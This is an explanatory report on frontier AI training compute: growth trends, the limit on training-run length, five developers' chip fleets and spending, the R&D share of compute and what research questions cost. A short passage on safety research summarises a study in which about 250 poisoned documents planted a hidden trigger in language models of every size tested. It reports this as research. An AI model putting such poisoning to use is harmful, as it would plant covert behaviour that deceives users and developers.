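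Other leading models had also stayed small. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold growth each year would have raised training compute more than fiftyfold over that period. The trend in the previous section follows the largest models, which were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was much bigger than most of its rivals but did not clearly outperform them.

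Progress in capabilities did not slow when the growth of training runs did. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year.

Epoch expected the exception to be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at one per cent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and any further increase would then cost about as much as enlarging the whole run. Epoch therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, although a shortage of good text or practice tasks could hold it back. Transformer also attributes the lull to AI companies running out of chips while they waited for new data centres.

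### Growth in 2026

The forecast seems to have been right. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first model since GPT-4.5 to start from a completely new pretraining run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. OpenAI did not disclose its size. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were the first models large enough to make good use of 1e27 FLOP.

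The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is better, because OpenAI itself called the run its largest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was the company's first on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer. 100,000 GB200s could perform about 5e26 FLOP a month, and at that rate the run would have passed GPT-4.5's estimated total within a month.

It is harder to tell whether growth has returned to its old rate, because OpenAI has not said how long Astra's training run took. Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4, which took about 5e26 FLOP to train. If compute had grown by a factor of 5 a year since then, the largest run would have reached about 3.3e27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 GB200s six to seven months. In three months, the same chips would do about 1.5e27 FLOP, which would mean growth by a factor of only 2.6 a year since Grok 4.

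Larger runs are likely to follow. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that another 400,000 chips were "coming online next", in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. He did not say how many would go to a single run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists estimates from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it is only indirect evidence about the size of final runs.

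### The limit on run length

Longer runs accounted for a third of the growth in training compute, but runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer that starts a run commits to the chips and methods available at the time. If the run takes several years, a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Past a certain length, a developer does better to wait and then train for a shorter time.

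The length follows from the rates of progress. Suppose that a developer must deliver a model in D months and waits s months before it starts. Methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by 1.35, so a month of training at a fixed budget becomes 4.05 times as productive each year. The useful work done by the deadline is:

useful work = (D − s) × 4.05^(s ÷ 12)

With a deadline 18 months away, a developer that starts training at once gets 18 units of useful work. One that waits 14 months and trains for four gets 20.5. The maximum is 25.7, which comes from waiting a little over nine months and training for 8.6. The best training time is 12 ÷ ln(4.05), or 8.6 months, for any deadline further away than that.

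That is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms will improve. If they improve by a factor of only 2 a year, the best length for a training run is about 12 months, and if they improve by a factor of 6 it is under 6 months. The calculation leaves out growth in the developer's budget, because Epoch thinks a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. It also assumes that progress is smooth, whereas new chips arrive in generations.

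Llama 3.1 405B trained for 72 days and GPT-4 for about 100. Since 2020, run length among the five largest language models at any time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, a little slower than the 1.53 in the table above for a wider set of models since 2018. If run length keeps growing at that rate, it will reach the limit around May 2027. The 90 per cent range for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached the limit already.

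Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through more or faster chips. Without the factor of 1.4 a year from longer runs, annual growth falls from a factor of 5 to about 3.6. Over three years, that means runs 47 times larger instead of 125. To keep the old pace, developers would have to enlarge their clusters faster or spread one run over several sites. Epoch's *AI scaling* estimates that the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so one site would not be enough to keep that pace.

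In 2024, Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of 2030. The projection assumed runs of two to nine months and accounted for limits on chips, electricity, data and communication between machines. A run of that size would use 400 times as much computation as Grok 4, and reaching it would take roughly threefold growth each year from July 2025. Epoch expected electricity to be the first constraint, followed by the supply of chips. Text was less pressing. Epoch's low estimate was that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for a run of about 6e28 FLOP.

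## How much computing power frontier developers use, and for what

Grok 4's final training run took an estimated 246 million H100-hours. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough chips to supply that many hours in about six days, although the chips were spread across several companies' data centres and OpenAI could not have used them all for one run. The leading developers have far more computing power than any single run needs, and they use most of it for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers that probably had the most computing power.

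### Five fleets at the end of 2025

Each figure is a capacity on a single date, in H100-equivalents, and covers chips for both R&D and inference.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
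| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI calculates each developer's fleet many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle 90 per cent of the results (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within that uncertainty. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

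The table counts the chips that a developer can use, whoever owns them and even if they sometimes stand idle. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get a share of their parent companies' chips.

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not exactly comparable. Cloud companies also run both developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI includes the chips used for this in Anthropic's total, since Anthropic pays for them, but not in OpenAI's, since OpenAI does not. This choice could move either company's figure by 10 to 25 per cent.

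### Where the estimates come from

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, and it did so as electrical power. How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chip, so Epoch AI divides the power OpenAI added each year among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales at the time, allowing one and a half to six months for installation. As a check, it also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate.

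The estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 is based on a memo from its rival OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest, and the estimate allows for this. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. This may be because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. Its largest known site, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e, so a total of more than a million is plausible.

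Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it does not say how many its AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of them were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. Epoch's staff then guess that DeepMind's models account for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall:

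5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

DeepMind's estimate is so uncertain because the two guesses behind it have ranges of 20 to 61 and 40 to 81 per cent. Meta's estimate is uncertain for the same reason. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, about three-quarters of which were running, and Epoch assigns roughly half of the running capacity to the AI laboratory. Meta uses the rest to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

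SpaceXAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate, because its parent company, SpaceX, described its two Colossus sites in a stock-market filing. The sites had about 554,000 H100e, and the company probably rented or owned another 60,000 elsewhere. Epoch AI also publishes a slightly higher total of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a new cluster was already running.

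### Growth and the budgets for 2026

OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years its computing power grew about seventeenfold, from the equivalent of roughly 103,000 H100 chips. Power capacity grew only about ninefold, and better chips account for the difference. The starting figure is rough, since 0.2 gigawatts could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25.

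OpenAI's president, Brockman, testified in May 2026, in the company's court case with Elon Musk, that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) puts the 2017 figure at about $30 million, which implies average growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. The $50 billion is roughly three times what OpenAI spent in 2025. It is a running cost, mostly rent, for data centres that OpenAI does not get to keep.

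At $1.50 to $2.00 per H100e-hour, $50 billion would pay for an average of 2.9 to 3.8 million H100e over the year. Buyers who need chips at short notice may get much less for the same money. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, in which case Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $50 billion would pay for only 1.3 million H100e.

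Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, from a lower base. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That is more than the $8.95 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports for the first half of 2026, a figure from the prospectus Anthropic filed that October to sell shares to the public. The prospectus also lists contracts for future capacity, some of which Anthropic can cancel. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds these up to roughly $800 billion over the years to 2036, and estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered.

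The end-of-2025 ranking may be out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's construction more than replaced the capacity it rented out, and by mid-2026 SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e for its own use.

### The share of the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, but not all were running, because chips take time to install. If installation took three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it took six months, about 12 million were. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent and the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30 per cent. All five developers together probably had less than half.

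Their later estimates agree with this. The five figures for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of 16 million. Smaller AI companies and customers who run open-weight models use much of the rest. Some also goes to recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, hold a rising share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two companies started with a combined 20 per cent and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Others already hold long contracts for many of the chips the two companies do not use, so a large new buyer, public or private, could not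 simply rent the rest.

### Customers and research

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, so research and training took nearly three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the two was roughly equal in 2025. From OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33 per cent, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, calculate that inference cost about $8.8 billion that year, almost five times as much as in 2024. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the 2025 inference spending went on ChatGPT users who don't pay.

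Research has a larger share in OpenAI's audited accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from the accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and recorded 62 per cent of that as research and development. These payments are an imperfect measure of compute, because they may include other services and OpenAI also rented from other cloud companies. R&D probably took between 45 and 60 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2024, but the dollar amount rose by at least half.

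By contrast, a shrinking share of Anthropic's compute bill has gone to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that this share was at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66 per cent, or $5.9 billion, in the first half of 2026. These shares are partly the outlet's estimates, since Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and does not publish how their use is divided. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more computing power than it had, so it could have used its research chips to serve them instead.

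Anthropic has begun to publish a little about how it divides its research compute, starting with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of that compute went to safety work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher. Six per cent of $5.9 billion would be about $350 million in six months, although the percentage and the $5.9 billion may not cover the same activities.

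A public computer for researchers has no customers to serve, so the fair comparison is with a developer's R&D compute rather than its whole fleet. OpenAI's R&D compute was about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

### What R&D compute pays for

The best-known breakdown of an R&D compute budget is for OpenAI in 2024. Journalists saw figures that the company gave investors that September, which included a forecast for the last three months of the year. The figures showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would make actual research spending in 2024 $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

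To find out how much of this went on final runs, Epoch estimated what they cost for the models that OpenAI released between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive, with a mid-range estimate of about $370 million. For GPT-4o, a smaller model, Epoch assumed between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $70 million at $2 per GPU-hour, using 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the top of the range was a hundred times the bottom. Together the final runs came to about $480 million, or 9.6 per cent of $5 billion.

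OpenAI's "training" category covers much more than the runs that produced released models, which accounted for about a sixth of its $3 billion training bill.

The other nine-tenths went on several kinds of work, and nobody outside the company knows the proportions. Researchers try out a new method on small models and then on larger ones, because a method that helps at one size may fail at the next, and a failure in one of these derisking runs wastes less computing power than one in the final training run. They also use existing models to write training text for new ones, which is inference but counts as R&D spending. Some jobs crash, and chips sit idle while staff find the fault. Some finished models are never released, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta trained on 32,000 H100s.

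Developers spend so much on experiments because researchers cannot tell which of their ideas work without testing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that treats research as a product of two inputs:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. Doubling the compute with the same staff makes progress 1.37 times as fast, doubling the staff with the same compute makes it 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. One modeller chose the exponents, and a different pair would change these numbers. But under any formula of this kind, a developer that hires more researchers has a reason to buy more chips for them.

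### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu looked for other cases. They found two, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
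| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The companies did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP for each model and converted it to dollars with the rental formula. They included models released up to three months after the spending period, because companies pay to develop a model before releasing it. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Market prices and chip performance affect all the runs, so each repetition used the same two values for every model. Errors in those values therefore do not cancel out when the runs are added together.

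MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the research for Hailuo, but it shows how small the difference is between MiniMax and the other two. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its prospectus gives only what it paid outside suppliers, and it also used some equipment of its own.

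These are shares of spending. Shares of operations would be different, because experiments run at lower utilisation than final runs and so get fewer FLOP per dollar. If final runs took 10 per cent of the spending at 30 per cent utilisation, and everything else ran at 15 per cent, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the operations.

### Whether followers can skip the experiments

Followers can already match an older model with a cheaper final run. If leaders spend most of their money finding out what works, followers should also be able to skip many of the experiments. They can learn from published papers and conversations between researchers, and they can study a finished model's behaviour or train on its answers (called distillation). Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. Followers should then spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than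 leaders do.

MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has also accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. One of its models often identifies itself as Claude, but this is weak evidence of copying because the model could have picked up the name from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu do not think the question is settled, because the comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

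The split in spending between final runs and experiments is also an indirect test of how much followers save. If a follower saves on both, its total bill could fall a long way while the split stays the same. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, but their models were also smaller, and the figures do not show how much of the gap is due to savings rather than less ambitious models.

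The ratios give a rough range for a government that wanted to train a model itself. A programme with one run as expensive as Grok 4's, at $490 million, would need about $2.2 billion of R&D compute at MiniMax's ratio and about $5.1 billion at OpenAI's, excluding salaries. Both figures probably overstate the cost of a single model, because the companies' budgets also paid for unrelated research and work on later models. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all R&D, including staff, in the four months before GPT-5's release, but found no clear way to decide how much of that was for GPT-5.

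## Which research questions need how much computing power

Experiments take most of a frontier developer's R&D compute, and they vary widely in size. A researcher can answer some questions with one chip in half an hour, while others need a training run as large as those used to produce released models. The size of a public computer therefore limits which questions researchers can study on it.

The table gives one real example of each kind of research and the one-off compute it used. Most of the FLOP figures are estimates from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The chip-hours and prices are calculated from these figures, assuming 16-bit numbers, 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, so 1e21 FLOP costs about $1,400. The chip-hours for Pythia-1B come instead from timing tests, and those for Llama 3.1 405B from the training run itself.

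| Kind of research | Example | FLOP | H100-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a finished model's internals | LLM.int8(), 2022 | 1.4e21 | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 adapted to longer inputs, 2023 | 1.0e22 | 7,100 | $14,000 |
| Training a small model from scratch | Pythia-1B, 2023 | about 2e21 | 800 | $1,600 |
| Scaling-law study | Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.05e23 | 74,000 | $150,000 |
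| Testing a design change at useful scale | Multi-token prediction, 2024 | 3.9e23 | 270,000 | $540,000 |
| Pretraining a frontier-size model | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 3.8e25 | 31 million | $62 million |

### From one chip to a frontier cluster

The research that needs the least computing power uses a model that somebody else has already trained. To study how the model works internally, a researcher feeds it text and records its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is true. Running an 8-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6e17 FLOP in total. One H100 can do that in about half an hour, even at 10 per cent utilisation, for about a dollar.

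The example in the table needs far more computing power than that. Tim Dettmers and colleagues studied why large language models lose quality when their numbers are reduced to 8 bits, and traced the loss to a small number of very large activations. They ran models of up to 175 billion parameters, yet Barnett estimates that they used the equivalent of four A100 chips. With the largest open-weight models, memory becomes a problem before FLOP does. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and an H100 holds 80, so a researcher needs 11 H100s just to load it.

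Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller body of text, to teach it a skill or change its behaviour. It needs backward passes as well, so each token takes three times as much computation. Putting 30 million tokens through the same 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.4e18 FLOP, or about one H100-hour. In the table's example, Meta researchers trained Llama 2 further on long documents so that it could handle much longer inputs, a far bigger job than most fine-tuning.

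Researchers have to train a model from scratch when the question is about its training data or design. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, made the Pythia family of models for this kind of study, and trained the 1-billion-parameter version on about 300 billion tokens. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long such models take to train on the chips that universities own. One H100 would need 34 days for Pythia-1B. Eight would need 32 days for the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which is about $12,000 of rented time. The paper extrapolates from a few timed training steps, so a real run could take longer if anything broke.

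Scaling-law studies need more computing power because they involve training a series of models. DeepMind trained more than 400 for its 2022 study. Meta's study for Llama 3 used 6.6e22 FLOP, or about $93,000 at the table's prices. The final training run, which the study helped to plan, used nearly 600 times as much compute.

Testing a new design in models large enough to be useful can take even more compute. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took the most compute of any method on Barnett's list. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory while a model generates text, took 1.56e23 FLOP, or about $220,000 of compute.

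Large final training runs need far more computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a hundred times the compute of the multi-token experiments. Grok 4 took eight times as many hours as Llama. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3e24 FLOP, is one of the few well-documented runs between the multi-token experiments and Llama. The derisking runs that companies do before a large final run probably fall in this range too, but companies seldom publish them.

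### What open-weight models changed

Before developers began to publish the weights of leading models, a researcher who wanted to examine or adapt one had to train one or join a company that had. Now anyone with 11 H100s can run a probe on Llama 3.1 405B. Running ten million tokens through the model takes 8.1e18 FLOP, or about $45 of chip time, whereas training it took $62 million of chip time.

Most academic work on large models now relies on models that have already been trained. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classified the papers on large models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. About 49 per cent studied how finished models run, 36 per cent adapted finished models, and 13 per cent studied pretraining. The papers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. The pretraining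 papers reported significantly more chips than the rest, and Hao and colleagues found no other clear difference in chip numbers between types of paper.

Open weights are less useful for studying training itself. A finished model results from one set of choices, so researchers have to train another model to find out what different text or a different design would have produced. EleutherAI eased this problem for its Pythia models by publishing their training data and copies of the models saved throughout training, but few developers of much larger models do the same.

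### Why small results can mislead

Training a small model and assuming that the result holds for a large one is the obvious way to save money. It works for some questions. One reason it fails for others is that each training method has its own scaling curve. Suppose that method A's removable loss falls with compute as C^(−α) and method B's more slowly, as C^(−β). The compute that B needs to match A, divided by the compute that A uses, is then proportional to:

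C^(α/β − 1)

Suppose the losses of methods A and B fall as powers of compute, with exponents α = 0.10 for A and β = 0.08 for B. The compute B needs to match A, as a multiple of A's compute, then grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in A's compute. If the two methods tie at 1e16 FLOP, B would need 32 times as much compute to match A at 1e22 FLOP.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the network design it replaced in language modelling, seems to grow with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget, about 1.3e22 FLOP, gives the transformers of 2020 an advantage of about 350 times. This is a long extrapolation,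 because the largest model in the experiment had 29 million parameters. A small error in either curve's exponent would change the result a great deal.

OpenAI's 2020 advice to put extra compute mostly into larger models was wrong for a similar reason. OpenAI's researchers had fitted their curves to small models, where their rule and DeepMind's later one give nearly the same results. The difference grows with the size of the training run, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 2023 budgets, using DeepMind's rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

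Other improvements help about equally at every size. Sanderson and colleagues call these compute-independent. Their examples are FlashAttention, which does the same arithmetic faster, and a better way of marking each token's position in the text. They tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. Together, the compute-independent methods helped as much as up to 3.5 times the compute would have. The methods they expected to depend on scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, so a researcher with only the smaller model would have rejected them.

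A modest change in model size can reverse a result. Developers repeat text during training when useful text is scarce, and *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested different numbers of repetitions on text derived from Wikipedia. Repeating the text 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times at 35 million parameters, but 24 gave the lower loss at 80 million, by a margin equivalent to assigning about 15 per cent more probability to the correct token.

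*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) is more encouraging, because its results suggest that small runs may be good enough to rule out bad ideas, though not to choose among decent ones. Its experiments tested design changes that had helped a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a 3-billion-parameter one. All seven that finished training still helped, and two others that had done serious harm at the smaller size did so again. But the order of the seven changed so much that the ranking at 1.2 billion was no guide to the ranking at 3 billion. With only one run of each, the ranking could easily be noise.

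How researchers train the small model also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports on more than 20,000 runs that compared mixtures of training text. With ordinary settings, the small models' rankings of the mixtures only roughly matched a large model's, with a correlation below 0.75. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models. This change takes little extra computing power, but the researchers could tell that it worked only because they had also trained the large models.

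*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that no number of small experiments can settle whether a result will hold for larger models, so someone has to check it at a larger size. Overall loss is easy to extrapolate from small models because it falls smoothly as models grow. But a particular skill may be missing from every small model and appear only in a large one, which leaves researchers nothing to extrapolate from.

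### Safety questions that need training runs

Much safety research needs little computing power because it uses finished models. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests takes only inference, and looking for signs of deception in its activations takes little more. Testing a change to pretraining requires training a model with that change, because adding it to a finished model doesn't give the same result.

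One such change is to remove dangerous material from the training text. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text related to biological weapons. The filtered models were much harder to teach the missing knowledge by fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining, and their general skills did not suffer. They could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

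Based on Khandelwal and colleagues' timing for Pythia-6.9B, training a model of that size costs about $12,000, and the experiment needs at least two, one with the filter and one without. That is a lot of money for a university group but trivial for a company. The same comparison with models the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost $124 million. Unlike the small models, they would also show whether a more capable model can work out the missing knowledge from the chemistry and biology that remain.

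Some safety results have surprised people by staying the same as models grow. In another 2025 study, Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted poisoned documents in the pretraining text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Anyone who assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text would have expected the larger models to be much harder to poison. Correcting that assumption required training the larger models, and even those were far smaller than frontier models.

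### What academics can use

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024. They recruited by word of mouth and on social media, and got answers from 50 people at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. Respondents could typically use one to eight chips, usually four, for days at a time, and some of the better-equipped could keep four for weeks. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, which had been on sale for over a year, and 85 per cent had no money for cloud computing.

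Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two to three days for a chip. Another 41 per cent said that their cluster could not run a single job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train, however long they are willing to wait. Most respondents used their chips for fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. About 17 per cent did pretraining experiments, on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

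"$100K or 100 Days" compares two ways to train Pythia-1B. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 and would finish in 8 days, while one with two RTX 3090s, a desktop graphics card, cost about $4,000 and would take 108 days. On four A100s, carefully chosen software settings cut the time from 41 days to 18. Owning was cheaper than renting for anyone who could keep the machine busy, since eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

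Later evidence from published papers is consistent with the survey. Hao and colleagues found a median of four chips per paper between 2022 and 2024, with little change over time. Published numbers are probably too low. Of 140 papers whose authors also answered a questionnaire, 46 per cent reported fewer chips than the work had used, often because they left out some experiments.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest update in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025, including papers by company researchers. For each paper that reported its chips, they added up the peak 16-bit speed of the largest set-up. The median rose from 91 teraFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, equal to four A100s or 1.3 H100s. The growth came mostly from newer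 chips. Only 12 per cent of the 2025 papers that gave a chip count used nine or more.

A rise from 91 to 1,248 means growth of about 1.7 times a year. Training compute for frontier language models grew about 5 times a year over the same period, so the typical academic experiment fell further behind every year even as the hardware improved. The academic figures cover only papers that disclosed their hardware, which about half did in 2025, and they measure the chips' speed, not how long researchers used them.

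Papers that used more computing power received only slightly more recognition. The fifth of papers that used the most accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the total reported between 2020 and 2023, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. This suggests there is no shortage of good small-scale questions, but the figures leave out papers that researchers never wrote because they lacked chips.

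By November 2026 nobody had repeated the 2024 survey on a larger scale, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cites it to describe academic access. The paper reports that median spending on computing research at leading American research universities in 2024 was $6.1 million in states that get special federal help to compete for grants and $14.9 million in other states. A university that spent the whole $14.9 million on renting H100s, and nothing on salaries, would get 7.5 million chip-hours, a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B took to train. Public schemes lend out larger machines, but researchers at the top tier of universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on America's shared machines between 2014 and 2023.

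### Barnett's 36 innovations

Barnett's data show that academics have contributed to frontier models, although the evidence above suggests they should be unable to contribute much. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to know whether governments could slow the improvement of training methods by limiting access to chips. He calculated how much compute researchers had needed to develop the methods that developers actually use.

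He took two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models they were based on. He listed 36 pretraining methods that these models used or that inspired something in them, from the transformer itself to ways of splitting a model across many chips. For each method, he found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for that paper. Where the paper named its hardware, he also recorded the hardware's total peak speed. Some of the original researchers supplied figures by email.

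"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 transformer paper, shows how little computing power research can need. It trained all its models, including versions with parts removed to see what each part did, on one machine with eight chips. Barnett puts the total at 4e19 FLOP, which would cost about $60 on rented H100s today.

Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to compute a mathematically identical result, so their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One method for dividing a model among chips used a cluster with the peak speed of about 480 H100s, but only briefly.

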